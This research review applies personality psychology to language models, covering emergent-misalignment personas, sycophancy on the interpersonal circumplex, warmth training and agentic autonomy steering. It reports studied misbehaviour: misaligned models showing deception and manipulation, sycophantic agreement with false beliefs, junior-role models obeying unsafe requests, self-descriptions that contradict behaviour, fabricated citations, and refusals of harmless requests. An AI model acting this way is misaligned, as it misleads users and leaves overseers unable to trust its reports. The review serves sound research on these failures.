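The human dark factor involves gaining something at other people's expense. A model that gives dangerous advice about car brakes gains nothing, so it behaves more like a fictional villain or a satirist than a selfish person. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) supports this reading. Harmful training in four open models strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters that users invent to get around a model's safeguards. When the researchers searched for web pages that matched the features responsible for misalignment, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These matches don't prove that the pages created the features, but if they did, the model's dark core would reflect how writers imagine bad people, which may differ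 from how selfish people behave.

If harmful training simply selected a dark character, the model should also describe itself like one. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with a questionnaire about moral values. Ordinary models asked to play toxic characters gave low scores to care and fairness. Most models trained on insecure code still gave high scores to both, and to nearly everything else on the questionnaire. Those answers don't look like a callous personality's, though a deceitful one might also claim to care.

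Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer as 100 different people, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale for 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. On a Big Five questionnaire, the figures were 30%, 27% and 60%. The answers also became less consistent across repetitions, but much of this change also occurred after training on secure code. These results add to the doubts about the extreme answers in the dark-triad experiment, because harmful training can produce such answers even when the training data contains no questionnaires.

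Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (2026), found little such damage in the arrangement of trait directions inside models. They located directions for the Big Five, the dark triad and traits such as sycophancy, and the arrangement stayed highly stable after harmful training. This suggests that harmful training mostly moves a model to a different position within the same arrangement, which is easier to reconcile with a shared dark dimension.

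The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a map of traits could stay largely intact while the last layers blurred some of the differences between characters. In the one model whose activations Costa and Vicente analysed, the number of dimensions that distinguish characters fell by 10.5% in the final layer after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra loss from insecure code was only half a percentage point.

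Aneja and colleagues also found that removing a direction for "evil" raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it brought misalignment below 3%. This seems to contradict the toxic persona results, but removing a direction is different from steering away from it. The direction may carry information about how good or bad a reply is, which a well-behaved model uses to choose good replies. Removing the direction would make good and bad replies harder to tell apart, while amplifying it could strengthen the signal the model relies on. If so, the model does have a general good-to-bad dimension, but amplifying "evil" doesn't always cause more harm.

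Misalignment may come from losing good traits as well as gaining bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it. The strongest protective features concern explaining things and giving advice. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that harmful training weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. People have no equivalent of that identity, so a factor based on human dark traits would not capture misbehaviour that comes from losing it.

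Researchers could connect the two lines of research by giving the Short Dark Triad and the 12 scenarios to models trained only on insecure code or bad advice. If emergent misalignment acts through the same core as the dark-triad training, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy should rise in proportions close to 1.49, .95 and 1.70. Overlap between training and test items couldn't explain such a match, since none of the training examples would mention manipulation or entitlement.

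## Agency and communion: sycophancy and assertiveness on the interpersonal circumplex

The dark traits describe people who exploit others. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and flattering them, looks like the opposite fault. We can compare the two on the interpersonal circumplex, which arranges ways of dealing with other people around a circle with two axes, agency (submissive to dominant) and communion (cold to warm). If sycophancy has a definite position on this circle, we can predict which changes to a model's manner will make it more sycophantic.

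### Two axes and eight styles

Timothy Leary proposed a circle of 16 interpersonal styles in 1957. Jerry Wiggins built a new version in 1979 from a large pool of trait adjectives. Its axes are dominance and love, which *Affect and interpersonal behaviors* (Yik, 2010) relates to agency and communion. Wiggins also began with 16 styles but later merged neighbouring ones into eight, according to *On the relationship between circumplexes* (Yik and Russell, 2004). The table follows the order in Gaines, Panter and colleagues (1997), with the styles 45 degrees apart.

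| Angle | Style | Score of someone with communion +1 and agency −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Warm, agreeable | +1 |
| 45° | Gregarious, extraverted | 0 |
| 90° | Ambitious, dominant | −1 |
| 135° | Arrogant, calculating | −1.41 |
| 180° | Cold, quarrelsome | −1 |
| 225° | Aloof, introverted | 0 |
| 270° | Lazy, submissive | +1 |
| 315° | Unassuming, ingenuous | +1.41 |

A person's position consists of an angle and a distance from the centre. With communion c and agency a, the distance is √(c² + a²), and the tangent of the angle is a/c. For communion of +1 and agency of −1, the distance is √2. The tangent is −1, so the angle is 315 degrees, which is 45 degrees below the warm end of the communion axis. This is the warm and yielding style, which *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a dataset of filmed conversations, describes as modest and accommodating.

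The angle shows what kind of style a person has, and the distance shows how pronounced it is. Someone with communion of +.1 and agency of −.1 is also at 315 degrees, but few people would notice their style. To get the last column of the table, we multiply the person's distance by the cosine of the angle between the person and each style.

Questionnaires work in the other direction, from eight scores to two. *SPSS CSIV32 Scoring*, a scoring script for one of them, calculates

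agency = ¼ [dominant − submissive + .707 × (arrogant + gregarious − aloof − unassuming)]

For the person in the table, that is ¼ [−1 − 1 + .707 × (−1.41 + 0 − 0 − 1.41)] = −1. Any bias that adds the same amount to all eight scores cancels out. This helps when testing language models, whose questionnaire answers often reflect bias more than traits.

Response bias doesn't seem to create the circle either. McCrae and Costa (1989), in *The structure of interpersonal traits*, compared 315 adults' answers on Wiggins's scales with Big Five ratings from the adults themselves, their peers and their spouses. They concluded that the circular order is not an artifact of response bias, and that extraversion and agreeableness define the circle. Leary's version fit a circle less well. *An Examination of the Leary Circumplex through the Interpersonal Check List* (1986) found that 1,016 students' answers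 came close to a circle only after correcting for acquiescence, with gaps in the hostile–submissive and friendly–dominant quarters.

Extraversion and agreeableness are roughly the agency and communion axes after a rotation. In the simplest version, extraversion lies at 45 degrees and combines warmth with dominance, while agreeableness lies at 315 degrees and combines warmth with yielding. We therefore can't tell from a high agreeableness score whether someone is kind or just gives way. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* tests a finer division, splitting agreeableness into compassion and politeness. If compassion lies near 0 degrees and politeness near 315, sycophancy should correlate more strongly with politeness than with compassion.

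### What the circle predicts about conversations

In an ideal circle, the correlation between two styles is the cosine of the angle between them, which is .71 for neighbours, 0 for styles at right angles and −1 for opposites.

The circumplex also predicts how people respond to each other, a pattern called complementarity. Warmth invites warmth and coldness invites coldness, but dominance and submission invite each other. Someone at (c, a) therefore invites a response at (c, −a). A friendly, confident user at 45 degrees invites a warm, yielding reply at 315 degrees. An arrogant user at 135 degrees invites a distant, passive reply at 225 degrees. *Seamless Interaction* adds that encounters usually go more smoothly when partners match on communion and differ on agency.

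In a study by Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, six models played pairs such as a head chef and a sous chef, and all six changed position more often when the argument came from the higher-status role (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*). Qwen 2.5, for example, did so almost 31% of the time, compared with 25% when the argument came from the lower-status role. Models in junior roles were also more likely to obey unsafe requests from senior ones. Preference tuning made almost no difference, so the models probably learned this from human text. Status isn't the same as dominance, though, since a head chef can be gentle and a sous chef may obey because the job requires it.

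Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, tested complementarity more directly. They had 40 people try to arrange an appointment with a simulated patient who started out hostile and domineering. The patient became warmer when users were warm, but the researchers had programmed it to adapt, so this isn't evidence of how ordinary chatbots behave. The users, who could respond freely, were submissive at first, as complementarity predicts, but most then settled at a moderate level of agency.

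Even that result is shaky, because GPT-4.1 mini scored the users' messages. On a separate set of 109 messages, it came within one point of human experts' agency ratings only about 30% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing on an 11-point scale. It did much better on communion, at 52–73%. Agency seems harder to judge from short messages than communion, which may partly explain weak effects for agency.

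Models often challenge unpleasant users rather than yield to them. *The Company You Keep* (Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 192 messages in which users describe manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour and ask for approval. The models criticised or corrected the behaviour in 90% of their replies. They were less reliable when the behaviour was only mildly bad, and Qwen3-Next endorsed it in 23% of those cases. The study tests complementarity only indirectly, because the users were describing how they had treated other people, not trying to dominate the model.

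### Two possible positions for sycophancy

None of these studies places sycophancy on the circle. One guess is 315 degrees, because a sycophant is friendly and gives way, but this is inferred from the definition of sycophancy and is not a published result. That position would be opposite the dark traits, which Jones and Paulhus (2011), in *Differentiating the Dark Triad within the interpersonal circumplex*, place in the region of high agency and low communion. If sycophancy instead follows from warmth alone, it would be at 0 degrees.

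If sycophancy lies at angle θ, and a change in a model's manner moves its communion by c and its agency by a, sycophancy should change in proportion to

c cos θ + a sin θ

| Trained manner | Communion | Agency | Change if sycophancy is at 315° | Change if it is at 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and yielding | +1 | −1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Warm and firm | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cold and yielding | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
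| Cold and firm | −1 | +1 | −1.41 | −1 |

The two placements give different predictions for the middle rows. If sycophancy is at 315 degrees, developers can make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic, provided they also make it firmer. At 0 degrees, making the model warmer would increase sycophancy even if they also made it firmer.

### Training models to be warm

The best experiment on warmth covers only the first and last rows. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on friendlier versions of ordinary replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Before this training, their error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 8.6 points higher on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on trivia.

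Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, some placed the user above or below the model, and some stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
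| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, they trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Telling the original models to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

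These controls are strong evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, but they don't show that it was warmth in the circumplex's sense. The warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have directly taught the models some yielding. The cold style was direct as well as unemotional, and directness is closer to agency than to coldness. The warm and cold models may therefore have differed on both axes, and either placement of sycophancy could explain the results. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

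Under complementarity, a submissive user should invite a more dominant reply, which fits the drop in the warm models' extra errors when users deferred to them. But by the same reasoning, users who placed themselves above the model should have increased those errors the most, and sadness increased them more. Sadness isn't a position on the circle and is closer to neuroticism, one of the three Big Five traits that, according to *Interpersonal perceptions of the five-factor model of personality*, psychologists often regard as largely internal. People also soften the truth for a friend who is upset, whether or not the friend is domineering.

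### Agreeable characters and the default assistant

Playing a character changes a model's manner without training. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every character on 40 agreeableness items about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Then, in character, it answered 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. Agreement scored 1, partial agreement 0.5 and disagreement 0.

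In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, with correlations from .22 to .87. In three others the correlation was negative, and the smallest model agreed with everything whichever character it played. The strongest negative correlation, −.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, reflects a small effect, because that model's agreement rate hardly varied between characters. Based on the reported standard deviations, raising agreeableness from its lowest possible value to its highest would lower the model's agreement rate by only about 7 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest correlation, gives a rise of 35 points.

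The positive correlations follow partly from how the traits are defined. A model that plays a confrontational critic has to disagree with people to stay in character, and cooperation, one of the four parts of the agreeableness score, means avoiding conflict. The score also can't separate warmth from yielding. If Shah and colleagues had included kind characters who enjoy an argument, they could have tested the second row of the table of trained manners.

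More surprisingly, in the nine models with a positive correlation, the average character was less sycophantic than the model without a character. Llama agreed at a rate of .36 by default but only .05 on average when playing characters. Extending its trend to a character with the highest possible agreeableness gives about .24, still below the default. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which relied on keywords and patterns and could miss agreement in an unusual voice. But if the gap is real, much of the default model's sycophancy comes from playing an assistant rather than from an agreeable personality, and the circumplex has no axis for the assistant role.

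Shah and colleagues place characters who agree less than the default in a "truthful zone". But the messages expressed opinions on topics such as politics, ethics and personal choices, and the researchers didn't score whether those opinions were right, so disagreeing with a sensible opinion also counted as less sycophantic.

### Whether people see warmth and sycophancy as separate

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to judge sycophancy instead of defining it through errors. In three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final scale has eight items in three groups:

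- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and trying to get into the user's good graces
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the second and third studies, people also rated the chatbot's empathy and Big Five traits. If we assume that extraversion is at 45 degrees, agreeableness is at 315 and the two are uncorrelated, we can use a rating's correlations with them as its coordinates. In the second study, sycophancy as a whole correlated .27 with extraversion and .47 with agreeableness, which puts it √(.27² + .47²) = .54 from the center at an angle of about 345 degrees. The next table gives the results of the same method for each part of the scale, with the second study's figure first. Rehani and colleagues report the correlations but don't calculate positions on the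 circle.

| Rating | Correlation with empathy | Estimated angle | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy overall | .32, .24 | 345°, 347° | .54, .31 |
| Uncritical agreement | .34, .34 | 337°, 344° | .52, .37 |
| Obsequiousness | .09, −.06 | 350°, unclear | .35, .06 |
| Excitement | .45, .45 | 354°, 344° | .45, .41 |

These estimates put sycophancy between the two candidate positions, closer to pure warmth than to the warm and yielding style. At 345 degrees, making a model warm and yielding would raise sycophancy by 1.22, while making it warm and firm would raise it by .71, so firmness would offset only part of the effect of warmth. The angles are rough because the personality questionnaire had just two items for each trait.

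The three parts of the scale relate to warmth differently. People who rated a chatbot as more empathetic also tended to see more uncritical agreement and excitement, but not more obsequiousness. In the third study, obsequiousness had almost no position on the circle. So obsequiousness seems separable from warmth, while uncritical agreement is harder to separate.

There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The same person rated empathy and sycophancy, and people who dislike a chatbot may call it both fawning and unfeeling. This halo effect would lower the correlation between obsequiousness and empathy, and could hide a real link. The correlations also combine chatbots instructed to agree and flatter with chatbots instructed to challenge the user. If the instructions to agree and flatter also made a chatbot sound kinder, they would make empathy and agreement correlate. Calculating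 the correlations separately for each kind of chatbot would show how much of the link remains.

The comparison between the two kinds of chatbot is more encouraging for developers, because it shows that a chatbot can question its users and still sound keen to talk to them. In the second study, the challenging chatbots scored much lower on uncritical agreement (2.70 out of 5, against 4.46) and obsequiousness (2.17 against 3.82), but only slightly lower on excitement (3.51 against 3.93). Excitement isn't quite the same as warmth, though, since someone can be enthusiastic about an argument without caring about the other person.

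Language models are poor at distinguishing enthusiasm from sycophancy. When Rehani and colleagues had three models rate 838 conversations, the models separated the two kinds of chatbot almost as sharply on excitement as on the other parts of the scale. GPT-4, for example, gave them average excitement scores of 4.92 and 2.76. Researchers who rely on these ratings may wrongly conclude that enthusiasm and sycophancy always rise together, even though people can tell them apart.

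In the study of users who described dark behaviour, Henestrosa and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the models' corrective replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the least caring tone and never endorsed the behaviour. Llama 3.3's tone was more than eight times as caring, and it failed to correct the behaviour most often. These results are consistent with a link between warmth and yielding, but four models that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish one.

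### Acting alone or asking the user

Agency also matters for models that carry out tasks, because they must decide when to act and when to consult the user. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering directions for five traits in a Qwen model with 35 billion weights: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (boldness in trying new approaches) and deference. The model worked through 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Before steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

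The table shows the effects of steering at the same strength, in standard deviations.

| Direction | Completing a task without asking the user | Number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +.94 | +1.00 |
| Tool use | +.68 | +.62 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +.25 |
| Risk calibration | +1.29 | +.26 |
| Deference | +.52 | +.75 |

When Yap steered any of the five traits, the main effect was that the model asked the user fewer questions. Yap concludes that the traits share one axis of agency, from deferring to the user to acting alone. Yap also measured deference, but counted a run as deferential if the model asked the user anything and as autonomous if it didn't. Deference and autonomy are therefore opposites by definition, so the fall in deference is not a separate finding.

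The autonomy measure has a worse problem. A model that stops using tools altogether also counts as autonomous, because it hasn't asked anything. The persistence and risk directions had the largest effects on this measure but hardly increased the other tool calls. Steering with the risk direction raised the share of runs with no tool calls from 38% to 70%. These two directions seem to have disrupted the model more than they made it independent.

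The other three directions did make the model do more on its own, but in different ways. Steering toward autonomy led it to run code, which it had never done before steering. A stronger push toward tool use led it mostly to search the web. A shared axis summarizes these three directions reasonably well, but it leaves out what the model does once it stops asking. The directions were almost at right angles, with no cosine above .09, although most came from different layers and are hard to compare. As with the Big Five directions, similar effects on behaviour don't require similar directions inside the model.

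Surprisingly, steering toward deference reduced questions to the user, possibly because Yap defined deference as taking instructions literally and avoiding challenges or suggestions. A model that behaves this way may do the task without asking, while a model that asks questions may be careful rather than submissive. Agency on the interpersonal circumplex concerns who gets their way in a relationship. An agent that runs code without asking could still be doing exactly what the user wants, so Yap's axis covers only part of what psychologists mean by agency. Yap didn't measure warmth, so the experiment can't show whether a more independent model would also be less sycophantic.

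### What the circle leaves out

The circle describes a model's manner toward the user, but sycophancy also depends on what is true. Warm agreement has the same position on the circle whether the user says the capital of France is Paris or London, but it is false if the user says London. A model can also be warm, yielding and honest. It might tell a patient that the dose they mention is above the safe limit, while acknowledging that the model could be mistaken and that the decision is theirs.

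In Ibrahim and colleagues' results, the warm models made 7.4 points more errors even when the user stated no opinion. The difference rose to 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief, so only about 3.6 points, a third of the total, depended on that belief. Some of the questions without a stated opinion may have invited a popular misconception, which would make a wrong answer a kind of agreement. That explanation works less well for trivia, where errors also rose, and greater submissiveness can't easily explain those errors.

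HEXACO covers part of what the circumplex misses by treating honesty-humility as a separate factor. Flattering someone to win their favour counts against honesty-humility however warm the flatterer is, which may be why obsequiousness was so hard to place on the circle. But honesty-humility describes sincerity, so a model can rate highly on it and still make false claims.

Researchers could separate yielding from inaccuracy by asking each question three times, with no opinion from the user, with a false one and with a correct one. A model that yields should do worse when the user is wrong, and better when the user is right, than when the user gives no opinion. A model that has only become less accurate should do worse in all three cases. Testing models trained in each of the four manners this way would show whether warm, firm models still yield, and whether they also get more facts wrong.

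## Where the inference from people to models breaks down

Suppose psychologists find that warm people tend to be deferential. A developer who is about to make a chatbot warmer might conclude that it will also start giving way to its users. With A for warmth and B for deference, the full argument is:

1. A and B correlate among people.
2. Models trained on human text share that structure.
3. The structure governs what happens to B when somebody changes A.
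4. So training a model toward A will move B.

The conclusion follows only if "structure" means the same thing throughout the argument. The first premise is about differences between people. The second could be about differences between released models, between the characters one model plays, or between directions in its activations. The third is about causes inside a single model. Evidence for one of these kinds of structure is at best indirect evidence for the others.

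### A correlation that describes nobody

Many human trait correlations are well established, at least in the populations psychologists usually study. But a correlation across people need not hold within any one person, as with typing speed and errors. Suppose a person's warmth on a given day is μ + w and their deference is μ + d, where μ is their usual level, assumed to be the same for both traits, and w and d are that day's departures from it. Across people, μ has a variance of 0.8. Each daily departure has a variance of 0.2, so each trait has a total variance of 1.

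Now suppose that half the people give way less on days when they are warmer than usual, with a correlation of −1 between w and d and therefore a covariance of −.2. For the other half, w and d are unrelated, so the average covariance is −.1. If a researcher surveys everybody once, the correlation between warmth and deference is

Var(μ) + average Cov(w, d) = .8 − .1 = .70

Yet nobody in this population becomes more deferential on warmer days.

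According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, a page on a Utrecht University methods site, Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychological processes are extremely unlikely to be ergodic, so patterns across people need not match patterns within one person over time. Later data support him. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, factor-analysed repeated Big Five answers from single individuals. Some people had two factors, others three or four, and the items loaded on them differently from person to person. The general factor in mental ability was also much less prominent within people than between them when 101 young adults did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions.

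A factor model that fits a population well may not describe the individuals in it. *The theoretical status of latent variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes simulations in which each person followed a different factor model. A model with one or two factors still fitted the whole population very well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

Borsboom and his co-authors also question whether a factor that describes differences between people can be a cause inside one person. The data support the claim that a less intelligent person tested in Einstein's place would have scored lower on an IQ test, but not that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Their account of how he does it includes perception, memory and a sudden insight, but general intelligence plays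 no role in any step.

Differences in height between people predict what happens when one person's height changes, since a shorter person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that moods might work like height, but they doubt that stable personality traits do. Researchers could check whether warmth in models works like height by training cold models until they are as warm as models that started out warm, then testing whether the two groups are equally deferential.

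Differences between people can be similar to changes within a person without matching them exactly, as smoking and cancer show. *Statistics is not measurement* therefore overstates the problem when it says that differences between people are uninformative about changes within them, and calls reasoning from samples to individuals the "ergodic fallacy". A correlation across people is a reason to look for an effect, but a poor guide to its size and sometimes to its direction.

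### Models have no natural population

The best defence of the second premise is that models learn from text by and about people. The arrangement of trait directions in Qwen matched people's impressions of fictional characters. Training a model to be an assistant can also make its self-descriptions more coherent. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the base models, self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals) rose reliably only with conscientiousness and agreeableness. In the instruction-tuned versions, it also rose with openness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism, mostly as it does in people.

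A correlation depends on the set of cases it is calculated from. A psychologist samples adults who already exist, but a researcher studying fine-tuned models decides which variants to create. Suppose warmth and deference are unconnected in a model, and both start at 0. Training it toward warmth raises warmth to 1 and leaves deference at 0, while training it toward deference raises deference to 1 and leaves warmth at 0.

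| Variants, with warmth and deference in brackets | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original (0, 0), warm (1, 0), deferential (0, 1), both (1, 1) | 0 |
| Original, warm, deferential | −.50 |
| Original, warm, both | +.50 |
| Original, both | +1 |

A researcher with only the last two variants would find a perfect warmth–deference factor, created entirely by the choice of what to train.

That choice can also hide a real link. Suppose that every change in warmth changes deference by half as much. Warmth and deference then correlate perfectly across the original model (0, 0), a warm variant (1, 0.5) and a cold one (−1, −0.5). If the researcher adds a warm variant also trained to be firm (1, −0.5) and a cold one also trained to yield (−1, 0.5), the correlation falls to zero, although warmth training still makes a model more deferential.

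Released models may be no fairer a sample than models whose traits were chosen by researchers, because developers choose the traits of the models they release, and those models also differ enormously in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed ability test results from a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size, and this factor disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size.

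The same thing could happen with personality. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found that larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, less neurotic, and lower in dark traits. If size correlates at .6 with each of two otherwise unrelated traits, the traits will correlate with each other at .6 × .6 = .36. This would look like a general factor of personality. But training a model to be more conscientious doesn't make it larger, so the correlation would be no reason to expect its agreeableness to change.

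A close match between human and model factors can also be misleading. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with Lithuanian survey respondents and tested whether their factors matched better than they would after shuffling the items. On a work engagement questionnaire, 10 of the models did no better than the shuffled items. Researchers who report only the congruence coefficient can't detect this, because it can still pass the study's threshold of .85.

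Models seem to have real individual differences. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair (2026) analysed 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words by ten open models. On average, 16.9% of the variation was specific to individual models and could not be explained by response bias or random noise. However, rating words is very different from behaving warmly or deferentially, and ten models are too few to establish which of their differences vary together.

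### One model and many characters

It isn't obvious whether a language model corresponds to a person or to a population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explicitly treats each model as an individual, as most users of these tests do. Tosato and colleagues suggest instead that training on varied internet text produces models that simulate many personalities at once.

Whether we treat the model or each character as the individual affects how we should read studies in which one model answers as hundreds of characters. If the model is the individual, differences between its characters are differences within an individual, and the ergodicity problem applies when we compare them with differences between people. If each character is an individual, the comparison is more natural, but we learn from it about the characters and not the model. Even if all the kind characters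 a model plays are timid, the model itself need not become timid when it is being kind.

This suggests the best defence of the third premise, that the structure governs what happens when somebody changes a trait. If training mainly selects one of the characters a model has learned to play, that character's other traits should come with it. The toxic persona that researchers found in GPT-4o after harmful training is evidence that this sometimes happens. But then the relevant correlations are between the traits of characters in text, and these depend on writers' implicit personality theories as well as on how people behave.

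### Different causes, and behaviour that people don't have

Human traits develop over years under the influence of genes, bodies and other people, while a model's traits come from its training text and whatever its developers reward. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that even if the questionnaire items behaved alike in people and models, the traits might not transfer, because human bodies and social lives shaped them.

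Different causes can produce similar correlations, but an intervention acts on the causes. Paroxetine may make people calmer and more outgoing by acting on serotonin. A model can learn from text that calm people tend to be outgoing, but it has no serotonin system to carry a change in one trait to the other.

Some of the behaviour that developers most want to predict has no close human counterpart. A person who cites a court case that doesn't exist is usually lying or badly mistaken, but a model can fabricate one without any apparent motive, in the same tone it uses for real cases. We could classify this as low honesty-humility, low conscientiousness or even high openness, and each choice would lead to different predictions about which other traits should change. Human data can't settle which choice is right, because personality questionnaires don't cover this kind of fabrication.

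*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* asks about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, instead of borrowing human traits. Its five factors are responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None of their 25 correlations with the Big Five remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With only 25 models, however, even a correlation of .53 was not significant after correction, so the two sets of traits may overlap more than these results suggest.

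### When self-descriptions don't predict behaviour

All three premises depend on measuring A and B, and in models the usual measure is a questionnaire. Han and colleagues compared 12 instruction-tuned models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. They measured risk-taking with a card game and social bias with a word-association task. For honesty, they checked whether models' confidence matched their accuracy on factual questions, half of which included made-up names or things. For sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then repeated the dilemma with a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether the answer changed.

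Only about 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the direction expected from human research, compared with 50% by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

These figures are only weak evidence against the analogy, because the ergodicity problem applies here too. The expected directions come mostly from differences between people, but the figures for individual models come from repeated runs of the same model under different prompts and settings. Agreeable people could conform more than disagreeable people even if no one conforms more on days when they are more agreeable. If a model's answers hardly vary between runs, a statistical test is also less likely to detect a relationship that exists.

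The study of 25 models compares models with one another, so it doesn't have this problem. It collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated some of them on the same five traits that the questionnaire measures.

| What the study compared across the 25 models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' self-descriptions and human ratings | .09 |
| Models' self-descriptions and ratings by other language models | .13 |
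| Human ratings and ratings by other language models | .51 |

Outside observers agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions were nearly useless. This was clearest for guardedness, where human and machine ratings correlated at .63, while self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

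Counting features of the text, which requires no raters, gave a similar result. Models' self-described verbosity correlated at only .12 with their word counts, while human ratings of verbosity correlated with word counts at .44. Self-descriptions still matched human ratings better on verbosity than on any other trait, with a correlation of .40, perhaps because people were rating needless preambles and offers more than length. The .40 is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models.

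Researchers who check a questionnaire only against judge models may wrongly conclude that it works. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's.

A human-like correlation between two questionnaire scores may reflect how models describe assistants. Training one of the traits could then change the other score without changing what the model does.

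### Scores that change with the order of the questions

The scores are unstable even as measures of self-description. Tosato and colleagues gave models the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad in 250 orders and with 100 paraphrases of each question. They set the models to always choose the most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness. Reordering alone caused large shifts in some models. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, the standard deviation of answers to the same question exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale.

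Rewriting the questions to suit language models didn't make the answers steadier. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, as they produced different justifications on different runs. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made the largest models more consistent but smaller ones much less so.

A standard deviation of .3 for one question overstates the instability of a trait score, because some of the variation cancels out when researchers average several items. But .3 is still large compared with the differences between released models. If half the variance in each of two scores comes from question order, and the order effects are unrelated, a true correlation of .60 will appear as .30. Researchers who compare a model before and after training using only one order of questions could also mistake an order effect for an effect of training.

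### Changing one trait in a copied model

Repeated testing largely solves the order problem, and it is much easier with models than with people, who remember earlier questions and get tired. A researcher can start a model afresh each time. If answers vary with a standard deviation of .3, the average of 250 independent answers has a standard error of .3/√250, or about .02.

Being able to copy a model is an even greater advantage. Nobody can compare Einstein with an otherwise identical but less intelligent Einstein, which is why Borsboom and colleagues found the statement about him so hard to interpret. A developer can make two copies of a model, train one to be warmer, and compare how deferential the two are. The unchanged copy shows how the model would have behaved without the training. This directly tests whether making the model warmer changes its deference, without assuming anything about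 how traits correlate in people.

If warmth training raises a deference score by .05 on a five-point scale, and answers again vary with a standard deviation of .3, about 565 independent answers from each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take little compute, but they would come from only one training run, so researchers also need runs with different examples and a control copy trained just as much on something else.

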